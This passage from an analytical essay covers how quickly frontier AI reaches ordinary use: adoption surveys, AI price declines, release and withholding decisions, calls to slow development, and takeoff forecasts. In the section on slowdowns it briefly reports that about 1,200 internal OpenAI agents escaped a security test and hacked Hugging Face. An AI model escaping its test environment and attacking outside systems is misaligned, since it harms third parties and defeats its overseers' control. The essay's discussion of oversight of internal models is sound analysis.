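Solar power and electric cars do not fit the pattern, partly because of the starting dates chosen. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a 1973 General Motors prototype, long before electric cars could compete with petrol ones.

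The figures for the newest technologies are probably too low. The data end in 2023, so a technology from 2009 can't yet show a lag of more than 14 years, and countries that don't have it yet are missing from the average. This cutoff can't explain the whole trend, because the lag was already falling among 19th-century technologies.

A technology's arrival is also a poor guide to how much people use it. Fink and colleagues found that, once a technology arrives, developing economies use it on average about half as intensively as advanced economies do. The figure for 4G counts people within reach of a network, whether or not they own a phone, and on that measure developing economies rank higher than advanced ones.

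### What is different about AI

According to the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release, whereas the telegraph and the car took about four decades to spread around the world. The comparison exaggerates the difference because it counts from the invention of the telegraph and the car but from the release of ChatGPT. AI still spread very quickly if counted from the publication of the transformer in 2017, which adds five years.

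AI could spread quickly because people already had phones, computers and internet connections. Technologies that need their own infrastructure or official approval can still spread slowly. WIPO reports that a genetically modified crop takes an average of 16.5 years from discovery to regulatory approval. American farmers then took about 10 years to plant modified cotton on 80% of the country's cotton land. South African farmers reached the same share in five years, partly because their regulators had a simpler approval process.

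AI might also do much of the adapting itself, as *Lab vs. Life* suggests. That would help most where the obstacle is a lack of expertise, and less where an old arrangement still works well enough that nobody wants to pay to replace it. This was the case with serviceable steam-powered factories, and may be the case today with a bank's 30-year-old computer system.

### Access, frequent use and reorganisation

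An employee may have access to AI, use it every day, or work in an organisation that has changed its procedures because of it. These stages can be years apart, and many surveys cover only one of them.

*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that the share of US businesses that had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023, when the Census Bureau began asking, to about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to cover AI use in any business function, and the share was then about 18%. The figures from before and after the change are not comparable, so they do not form a single trend.

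Under the broader question, the share of American businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. At that pace, it would reach half by about the end of 2029. The share in health care and social assistance was slightly above average, at 27.6%. This is surprising for such a heavily regulated field, but a clinic that uses AI only to draft letters counts the same as one that uses it to diagnose patients.

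Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) calculated from the Bureau's data that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that the share is above 60% in computing and publishing. The Bureau's figures may soon become harder to interpret because, since 19 October 2026, it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", its new name for AI under an executive order, and some businesses may not realise that the question still covers the chatbots they use.

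Individual use is more widespread but often infrequent or brief. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds used AI regularly, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

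Yotzov and colleagues also found that 69% of firms used AI, compared with about a quarter in the Census survey. Much of the difference is probably because the Census counts a shop with three employees the same as a large company and asks only about the previous two weeks.

None of these surveys directly measures how many firms have reorganised their work. If many had, we would expect changes in staff numbers, profits or productivity, and so far there is little sign of them. In a Census supplement from the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and cuts. About 18% of businesses were using AI at the time, so at least three quarters of those users reported no change in staff numbers from AI. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment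 or productivity over the past three years.

Evidence from later in 2026 is similar. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026) reported that output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, a rate at the low end of its range over the past two years.

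That rules out anything like the surge of the 1920s so far, but AI may still have had a small effect on productivity. The executives expected it to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years, less than half a percentage point a year, and ordinary variation could easily hide a change that small.

Building AI has had a more visible effect on jobs than using it. According to Lichtenberg, Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI, and 319,000 new construction jobs from data centres. The comparison is rough, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or stop hiring without announcing a layoff.

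### Why price is rarely the main barrier

AI's price has fallen faster than that of any earlier technology with good records. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell about 13-fold a year, four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries.

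In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could answer PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy for about 30 cents each. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that accuracy for 0.04 cents a question, about a 725-fold drop. Estimates of how fast the price of a given level of performance falls vary widely with the test and the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a five- to tenfold drop each year, and cites earlier estimates from about threefold to 1,000-fold.

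Use of AI hasn't exploded as prices have fallen, which suggests that price wasn't the main thing holding people back. AI was already cheap compared with people. An expert who charges $60 an hour and needs half an hour to answer one of those science questions would cost $30, a hundred times what o3's answer cost in January 2025. The later 725-fold price drop saved the customer less than another 30 cents per answer.

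Most of the cost of using AI at work also comes from things other than the AI itself. One commenter on Roodman and Bye's article noted that a company also pays for failed attempts, software to manage the AI and a person to approve the result. If a job takes $1 of AI and $19 of checking, a 13-fold cut in the price of AI reduces the total from $20 to $19.08. Another commenter asked how much of the price drop comes from AI companies selling at a loss, in which case some of it might not last.

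Price matters for the newest and heaviest uses, such as agent computing that costs some OpenAI researchers thousands of dollars a day, but it shouldn't remain a barrier for long. If prices fall 13-fold a year, an ability that costs 1,000 times too much for ordinary use becomes affordable in about 2.7 years. The wait might be shorter, because Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest soon after AI first reaches a given level, by about 75-fold a year. So when a company takes 10 years to adopt an ability, most of the delay is due to something other than price.

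### Software flaws

In computer security, AI has found flaws much faster than people have fixed them. By mid-November 2026, public records listed more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the software flaws its models have found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports that VulnCheck reviewed the ledger and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% of the total therefore had a recorded fix. Some reports may have been too recent for maintainers to have acted on them, and maintainers may have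 fixed other flaws before the ledger showed it.

Repair is the slow step because a maintainer has to confirm that the flaw is real, change the code without breaking anything else and release a new version, which users then have to install. AI can help write the change, but maintainers still have to decide whether to trust it. An organisation with enough staff can go much faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any full year before 2026, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, October 2026). Many smaller projects rely on a few people working in their spare time.

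VulnCheck found that attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws. But if that share stays the same while the number of recorded flaws doubles, attackers will exploit twice as many.

### Mathematics

Mathematicians have adopted AI quickly. By late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI, according to *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

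In mathematics, the slow step is understanding the results. A computer can check a formal proof without anyone learning why the theorem is true or what else follows from it. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accepted that AI could now solve major problems but argued that companies were harming the field by treating famous problems as a benchmark. In their view, solving these problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

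Mathematicians also haven't agreed on who should get the credit. Thousands have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author. Five outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof that a central theory in particle physics is mathematically well defined, but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, November 2026).

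People can use a correct theorem before they have settled any of this, but the delay limits how quickly mathematicians can build on it. Mathematicians used to settle at most a few of their best-known problems in a year, and now roughly the same number of people have dozens of new proofs to read, simplify and teach.

### Driverless cars

Waymo, the leading American operator of driverless taxis, analysed more than 270 million of its driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, Fortune, November 2026). The figures are Waymo's own and depend on how well it matched its cars with human drivers on similar roads, but a moderate error in the comparison wouldn't erase such a large difference.

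Even so, most people have never ridden in a driverless car. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, or roughly one for every 700 Americans. On 11 November 2026 California barred its cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of November it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026).

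The slow step is handling rare situations well enough to get and keep permission to drive. Crash statistics mostly reflect ordinary driving, so a car can have an excellent record and still do something alarming at a road closure. Waymo's cars are also likely to share mistakes because they run much the same software. Unlike one human driver's confusion, a software fault could affect every car that meets the same situation. This gives regulators a reason to act on a handful of incidents even when the average safety record is good. But keeping cars off the road when they are safer than human drivers leads to more deaths.

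More intelligence might help less with self-driving cars than with mathematics. A company can simulate unusual roadworks, but it has to think of them first, and a regulator will want evidence from real roads.

### When poorer countries adopt AI later

Differences between countries could add a further delay. When the leading economies grow slowly, a country that adopts their technology 10 years late doesn't fall very far behind. If AI makes them grow quickly, the same 10-year delay would lead to a much larger income gap.

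A simple model of catch-up growth makes this precise. Suppose rich and poor countries would grow at the same rate without AI. As machines take over more tasks, AI adds *b*(*t*) to growth in the leading countries in year *t*. A follower gets the same boost *D* years later. The ratio of the leaders' income to the follower's then rises by a factor of

exp(the sum of *b* over the last *D* years)

and once the boost has settled at a constant *b*, the factor is e^(*bD*).

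In the following example, growth without AI is 2% a year. In the leading countries, AI raises it steadily to 18% over 15 years, after which it stays there. The leaders start out five times as rich as the follower. (The numbers are illustrative, and growth compounds continuously.)

| Years since AI began to raise growth | Leaders' income as a multiple of the follower's, 10-year lag | The same, 5-year lag |
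|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| 15 | 14.5 | 9.7 |
| 20 | 21.7 | 11.1 |
| 25 | 24.8 | 11.1 |

With a 10-year lag, the follower's income is 5.5 times as high after 25 years as at the start, while the leaders' is 27 times as high, so the ratio between them grows about fivefold. Income per person in Britain went from very roughly five times Mali's in 1800 to about 25 times today. In this example, AI therefore widens the income ratio about as much in 25 years as industrialisation did in two centuries. Halving the lag more than halves the final ratio of the leaders' income to the follower's, and the income gap stops widening five years sooner.

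The lag partly depends on wages. A company has little reason to buy a machine that costs more than the workers it would replace, so machines have to become much cheaper before they pay in a country with low wages. If the price of a machine halves every *h* years, and machines are *m* times less competitive with workers in the poorer country, the lag is

*D* = *h* × log₂ *m*

A country with a tenfold disadvantage would lag about 10 years in affording a robot whose price halves every three years, but less than 11 months in affording AI software that gets 13 times cheaper every year. Poorer countries might therefore be able to afford AI for office work almost as soon as rich ones, but wait much longer for robots, driverless lorries and automated farms. These countries also tend to have less reliable electricity and higher interest rates, and to depend more on farming and mining. Fink and colleagues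 found that developing economies use combine harvesters only about a fifth as intensively as advanced economies, even after adopting them.

The model assumes that machines eventually do most physical work as well as mental work. If they don't, poorer countries could specialise in physical work, for which they have plenty of young workers, and the gap would be smaller. The model also leaves out trade. Rich countries would need more minerals to build machines, and might sell better and cheaper goods in return, though people would still need enough income to buy them.

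The lag may not be fixed. AI might shorten it by supplying skills that a country lacks, such as the chemical engineering needed to run a plant. But a lagging country might never reach the leaders' level of automation, just as many countries still haven't fully adopted electricity. In that case, the gap would keep growing.

The most important assumption is the growth rate. If AI adds half a percentage point to annual growth, roughly as in Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, instead of 16 points, a 10-year lag widens the income ratio by only about 5%.

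## How release decisions and deliberate slowdowns change the gap

No country can adopt a model that its developer hasn't released. Part of the gap between frontier AI and ordinary life therefore depends on companies' decisions about when to release a model and who may use it. Companies or governments could also decide to slow frontier development.

### Models that stay inside

Chan and colleagues note that AI companies use new models for their own research before releasing them. Outsiders rarely learn how long this internal use lasts, but a few cases from 2026 give some idea.

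Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos in April. According to Channels TV, only a small number of vetted organisations could use it around June because of its cybersecurity abilities. By 9 November Anthropic was offering one underlying model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic, November 2026). Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2. The public got a model of this class within seven months, but without unrestricted use of its most dangerous abilities.

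The public knows of some models only through their results. On 5 October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted two standard assumptions about how hard certain problems are for computers, with a proof from an internal Anthropic model (*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, October 2026). On 30 November, Anthropic published an internal Claude model's results on lattice cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers (*AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, The Record, December 2026). The two results may have come from different models, but if one model produced both, Anthropic had been using it for at least eight weeks without releasing it.

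Withholding a model adds directly to the adoption lag. A six-month delay hardly matters to a hospital that takes 15 years to adopt anything, but it triples the lag for programmers who would otherwise start using the model after three months. If the frontier were advancing at 10 times its old pace for a year or more, those programmers would fall behind by 7.5 years of progress at the old pace, instead of 2.5.

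Automated research gives companies a stronger reason to withhold models. A model that can do AI research is valuable inside the company before anyone can buy it, whereas one that only answers customers' questions earns nothing until it is on sale. Selling the research model also gives rivals the same help, and serving customers uses chips that the company could use for research. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that the competitive advantage from automating scarce expertise is too valuable for companies to give up. This motive is growing quickly. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that AI did 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

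Companies need revenue to pay for chips, so they are unlikely to stop releasing models altogether, but they could sell a weaker version and keep the best one. Staff may already have a more useful version than customers do, because companies often internally use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request.

### What outsiders can see

Withholding a model from release widens the gap and hides it. Kwon and Casper examined what outsiders would learn about internal models under American and European rules as of January 2026.

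California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to send regulators a confidential quarterly summary of the risks from internal use. Both laws refer to "extensive" internal use without defining the term. The companies decide when they have changed a model enough to disclose it, and regulators have no independent way to check the summaries. Kwon and Casper think the European Union's AI Act probably covers most internal use too. But developers must give regulators a detailed report on a model only when they put it on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mainly see a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

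A proposed federal law would let officials demand a developer's code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they would first have to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site.

Embedded evaluators are the nearest equivalent in AI. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic can redact their reports, as it did with METR's assessment, but can't veto them. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI, November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

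These arrangements make the gap easier to see but don't change its size. METR's access to Anthropic, for example, doesn't get new AI into schools any sooner. The arrangements could still matter a great deal for a slowdown, because companies would need someone to confirm that their rivals had slowed too.

### How quickly open models catch up

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long a company can keep an ability scarce. Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026). The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026).

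If that cybersecurity lag holds, restricting a dangerous ability gives defenders about half a year before a model that anyone can download has it too. They may need longer, since most of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger still had no recorded fix in November.

Raschka compared open-weight models with public ones, so open-weight models are further behind the best internal models than that comparison indicates. The next table assumes that a company uses each model for two months before releasing it (an invented figure) and that open-weight models match it three months after release.

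| Frontier's pace | How far public closed models trail the internal frontier | How far open-weight models trail it |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 2 months of progress | 5 months of progress |
| Twice as fast | 4 months | 10 months |
| 10 times as fast | 20 months | 50 months |

The delays are the same in every row, but the difference in ability grows with the frontier's pace. At 10 times the old pace, people using open-weight models would be more than four years of progress behind the laboratory, even though they would never wait more than five months for any advance.

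The lag stays constant only if open-weight developers speed up as much as the frontier does. If they start three months behind and continue at their old pace while the frontier moves twice as fast, they will be seven and a half months behind after a year. The lag is more likely to grow if the leading companies withhold their best research models, because other developers then have weaker tools.

### Calls to slow down

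In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that became necessary. They included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026).

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the time had come to pace frontier AI development. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which roughly 1,200 internal OpenAI agents got out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident also shows that a model can affect outsiders before they can use it.

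Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. His plan starts with embedded evaluators, then moves to limits that companies in democratic countries agree on, and then to coordination with authoritarian governments.

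Alongside his follow-up essay on 30 November, Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the main initial training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, a company improving twice as fast as before would lose only about three months of progress at the old pace. The actual loss should be smaller, because the delay doesn't cover the rest of Anthropic's research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026).

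Anthropic's new "speed limit" could matter more. The company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026). If a round of improvement now takes three months, a 14-day wait makes it about 15% longer and a 90-day wait doubles it. The same wait would slow progress proportionally more if AI shortened the rounds. With a 90-day wait, a company could complete at most four rounds a year however fast its AI worked, which by Ord's argument would rule out infinite growth.

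The rule slows the frontier without making a company withhold its current model from customers, so it should narrow the gap. But its effect depends on what counts as a new model. Kwon and Casper point out that companies can keep changing an internal model in small steps, none of which looks important by itself. A company could greatly improve its research AI this way without ever triggering the rule.

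### Narrower, but perhaps longer

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a much larger slowdown. Its authors, several of whom also wrote *AI 2027*, call it "Plan A" because they are recommending it, not predicting it. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier.

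Life still changes enormously under Plan A. By the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans are in paid work, according to Rodriguez and Cox, who introduced a podcast interview with Kokotajlo about the plan. In 2018 Christiano predicted a similar world, one that AI transforms before anyone builds superintelligence, but in Plan A governments have to bring it about on purpose.

The next table shows how a ten-year delay could change the gap. It starts from the invented example in the first section, in which laboratories make 20 years of progress in two years and adoption takes five years.

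| What laboratories do | Peak gap (years of progress) | Years until the gap is back to normal | The same, if ordinary life can absorb at most two years of progress per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make 20 years of progress in 2 years | 23 | 7 | 23 |
| The same, then stand still for 3 years | 23 | 6.7 | 20 |
| Make 20 years of progress in 12 years | 8.3 | 17 | 17 |

Spreading the progress over 12 years cuts the peak gap by almost two thirds. If ordinary life could absorb any amount of progress after five years, the slowdown would also make the gap last 10 years longer. But if people and institutions can absorb only two years of progress per year, the slowdown ends the gap six years sooner, because laboratories never get as far ahead.

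Stopping after the burst achieves much less, because the gap is already at its widest and 20 years of progress still has to spread into ordinary life.

Governments could also help everyone else catch up. Chan and colleagues want them to prepare emergency plans, bring AI safely into policymaking and give citizens and civil society timely access to capable systems. They also want better medical defences, because AI may speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to make and deliver every dose of a vaccine. These measures would shorten the adoption lag where falling behind is most dangerous. Some legal and physical safeguards take years to set up, so governments would have to start work on them before an intelligence explosion.

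Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limits on how much frontier AI's abilities may grow in a given period, and ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres. They also suggest independent tests before a company uses a model internally, since tests before public release may come too late.

### Would rivals slow down too?

Companies that would all prefer a slower race may still keep racing, because any company that slows down alone falls behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Bentley University mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Elon Musk would never agree to one. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Musk and OpenAI's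 Sam Altman later responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal. But approving of an essay doesn't commit them to anything, and some forms of coordination between competitors may be illegal without the government's help.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. That may be true of a six-week delay, but it is doubtful for "an extra year or two" unless limits on chip exports widen the lead or China also slows down, because the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the best public American ones.

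Racing may not protect the lead either. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher built in the near future, and perhaps the model itself. They call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* also describes a joint regulatory regime with China as the "linchpin" of that plan.

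Each side would need to know that the other was keeping its word. Inspectors could watch large data centres fairly easily, but a small team testing new algorithms is much easier to hide. How well chip controls would work therefore depends on the disputed question of whether thinking can replace computing power. If AI research needs huge experiments, controlling the chips would control most of the progress, but otherwise a secret project with few chips could keep going. Plan A's public research would leave such a project with less to gain, and its "mutually assured compute destruction" would presumably let each side destroy the other's AI chips in response to cheating.

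### What delay would cost

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so a slowdown of a year or two could be fatal for some patients.

Delaying AI harms patients less if its benefits would have been slow to reach them anyway. In the last table's example, after seven years the fast path has given ordinary life 20 years of progress and the slow path only 3.3, a loss of 16.7 years. But if ordinary life can absorb at most two years of progress per year, the fast path has given it only four, and people have lost very little by then on the slow path. Slowing AI therefore does the least harm where trials, permits or construction already hold its benefits back, and the most in fields such as programming, where people can use a better model at once.

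### Who controls the brake

A company that asks everyone to slow down while it is ahead invites suspicion. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei published his September essay, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. When Amodei proposed in June that the government should be able to block dangerous releases, Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance.

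Giving governments the power to slow AI companies creates a different danger. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except one it favours. That company could then get much further ahead of everyone else, and the public might see only that AI in general had slowed down.

Amodei addresses part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) by calling for a law and applying some of its rules to Anthropic first. Whom the law helped would depend on its details. The leader would stay in front if every company had to slow by the same proportion, but others could catch up if the limits applied only above a certain level of ability, because the leader would reach them first. Chan and colleagues lean towards the second approach for reporting and auditing, with the strictest requirements for companies at the frontier.

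## How forecasters have estimated the interval, and how well they have done

The case for slowing AI down depends partly on how long AI would take, if nobody intervened, to go from human-level to superhuman and from the laboratory to ordinary life. Forecasters have tried to estimate these times by surveying AI researchers, building models of AI progress and extrapolating recent trends. Most of this work is about AI's abilities, and very little is about adoption.

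### What AI researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers conducted in autumn 2023. Some respondents estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated the same for every occupation, and their combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116.

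Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". If respondents followed it, none of the 69 years between these dates is an adoption lag, and there should hardly be a gap, because machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues nonetheless come close to treating the gap as an adoption lag when they write that the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability.

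Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the difference. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction and included adoption. Those who got the occupations question had just estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious. Or perhaps the word "occupations" made people think of physical work and "tasks" didn't. That last explanation fits poorly with the fact that when respondents named an occupation likely to be among the last to become automatable, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics.

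We can't tell from the survey exactly how much of the gap comes from adoption, but the pattern of answers suggests that wording explains a lot of it. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the same data and finds that the gap is far larger at higher probabilities. The table combines that paper's figures for 20% and 80% with the published ones for 10% and 50%.

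| Chance that machines can do it | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years |
| 20% | 2031 | 2051 | 20 years |
| 50% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 80% | 2110 | 2843 | 733 years |

A steady adoption lag would move all the dates by about the same amount, and researchers are unlikely to expect adoption to take 733 years. The year 2843 comes from averaging all respondents' probabilities. Most thought full automation of occupations was nearly certain by 2500, but a sizeable minority gave it a low chance by then.

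Smaller changes in wording also had large effects. Respondents who gave the year by which they thought the tasks milestone had a 50% chance of being reached put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for particular years put it 34 years away.

The researchers' views on superhuman AI are also hard to reconcile with 2116, the date by which machines are supposed to have an even chance of being better than people at every job. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of the tasks milestone, and a 60% chance within 30 years. If that milestone came in 2047, vastly superhuman AI would be more likely than not by 2077, 39 years before 2116. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz asked whether researchers really expected to have AI that could do everything better and then "sit on that for several generations".

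Adamczewski treats the two questions as different ways of asking about the same event. He combines them and gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This seems the most sensible way to use the data, but it means the survey provides no estimate of the adoption lag.

A newer survey, from 2024, had 1,580 respondents. The organisers' headline, in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, was that respondents expected advanced AI "sooner than we thought". Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median respondent expected AI to first solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054, but this took less than two years.

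In 2023 only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, though that isn't unusual for such a large survey. In her *FAQ* on the method, Grace recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates. They are poor evidence about dates, though they do help show how widely researchers disagree.

### Davidson's model of takeoff

Tom Davidson's 2023 model calculates the length of takeoff from how much more computing power it takes to train AGI than weaker AI. Davidson's median guess was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ arithmetic operations. He guessed that training AI able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times fewer.

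If effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, grows by a constant factor each year, then

years of takeoff = log(effective-compute gap) / log(annual growth factor)

Davidson expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. The table shows how long takeoff would last with different gaps and growth rates.

| Gap between 20% and 100% of tasks | Growth of 5 times a year | 20 times a year | 100 times a year |
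|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| 10,000 times | 5.7 years | 3.1 years | 2 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 8.6 years | 4.6 years | 3 years |

In the full model, progress speeds up during takeoff because AI gradually takes over tasks in software and chip research. Davidson's simulations suggested that this acceleration makes takeoff about 2.5 times shorter. He gave takeoff a 50% chance of lasting less than three years, a 25% chance of less than one and a 20% chance of at least ten. He expected superintelligence less than a year after takeoff ended, because companies would have a vast supply of AI researchers.

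The size of the gap is the most speculative part. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and training a model three times as large takes roughly ten times as much computing power if the training data grows in proportion. If a chimpanzee couldn't do 20% of our cognitive tasks however hard anyone trained it, a tenfold gap might be enough. But AI's abilities are very uneven, so it might do the easiest fifth of human tasks long before it can do the hardest, as ordinary software already does with arithmetic. The gap could therefore also be far larger than 10,000-fold.

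The results also depend on how much computing power AGI needs. When Davidson lowered that requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ operations, the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year rose from 25% to 40%. When he measured takeoff from the point at which AI could automate 20% of AI research, instead of 20% of all cognitive work, the chance of a takeoff lasting less than three years fell from 50% to 30%. He expected AI research to be automated earlier than most other work, so takeoff by this definition starts sooner and lasts longer.

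Davidson also guessed at the adoption lag, which his model doesn't calculate. He thought that if AI did what people intended, it would take about ten years to go from using it for 20% of economic tasks to using it for more than 95%. Suppose those ten years began as soon as AI could do the first 20%, with AGI arriving three years later and superintelligence a year after that. Superintelligence would then exist for about six years before AI was doing 95% of the work. If adoption started later, the gap would be longer.

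This is one of the few estimates that cover both intervals, but it is rough. Davidson based the ten years on the slow spread of computers and the internet, resistance from workers and companies, and caution about letting AI make important decisions. He only weakly expected adoption to be slower than the growth in ability, and noted that a superhuman AI might persuade regulators to let people use it.

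Davidson's model originally gave 2040 as the date for AGI, which now looks too late. According to the AI Futures Project, computing power and algorithms both improved faster than he had assumed, and updating the model with newer data moves AGI to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### How the AI Futures Model differs

The AI Futures Project published its own model in December 2025. It keeps the idea of effective compute, but extrapolates METR's time horizon for coding tasks rather than using the human brain to estimate how much compute AGI needs. This has the advantage of using evidence about real AI systems, but forecasters still have to guess how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace a company's programmers.

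The model also focuses on AI research, whereas Davidson's follows tasks across the whole economy. The model has three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In the second, AI improves its "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them) until it becomes a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). In the third, AI improves itself until it becomes top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which at least matches the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and eventually superintelligence.

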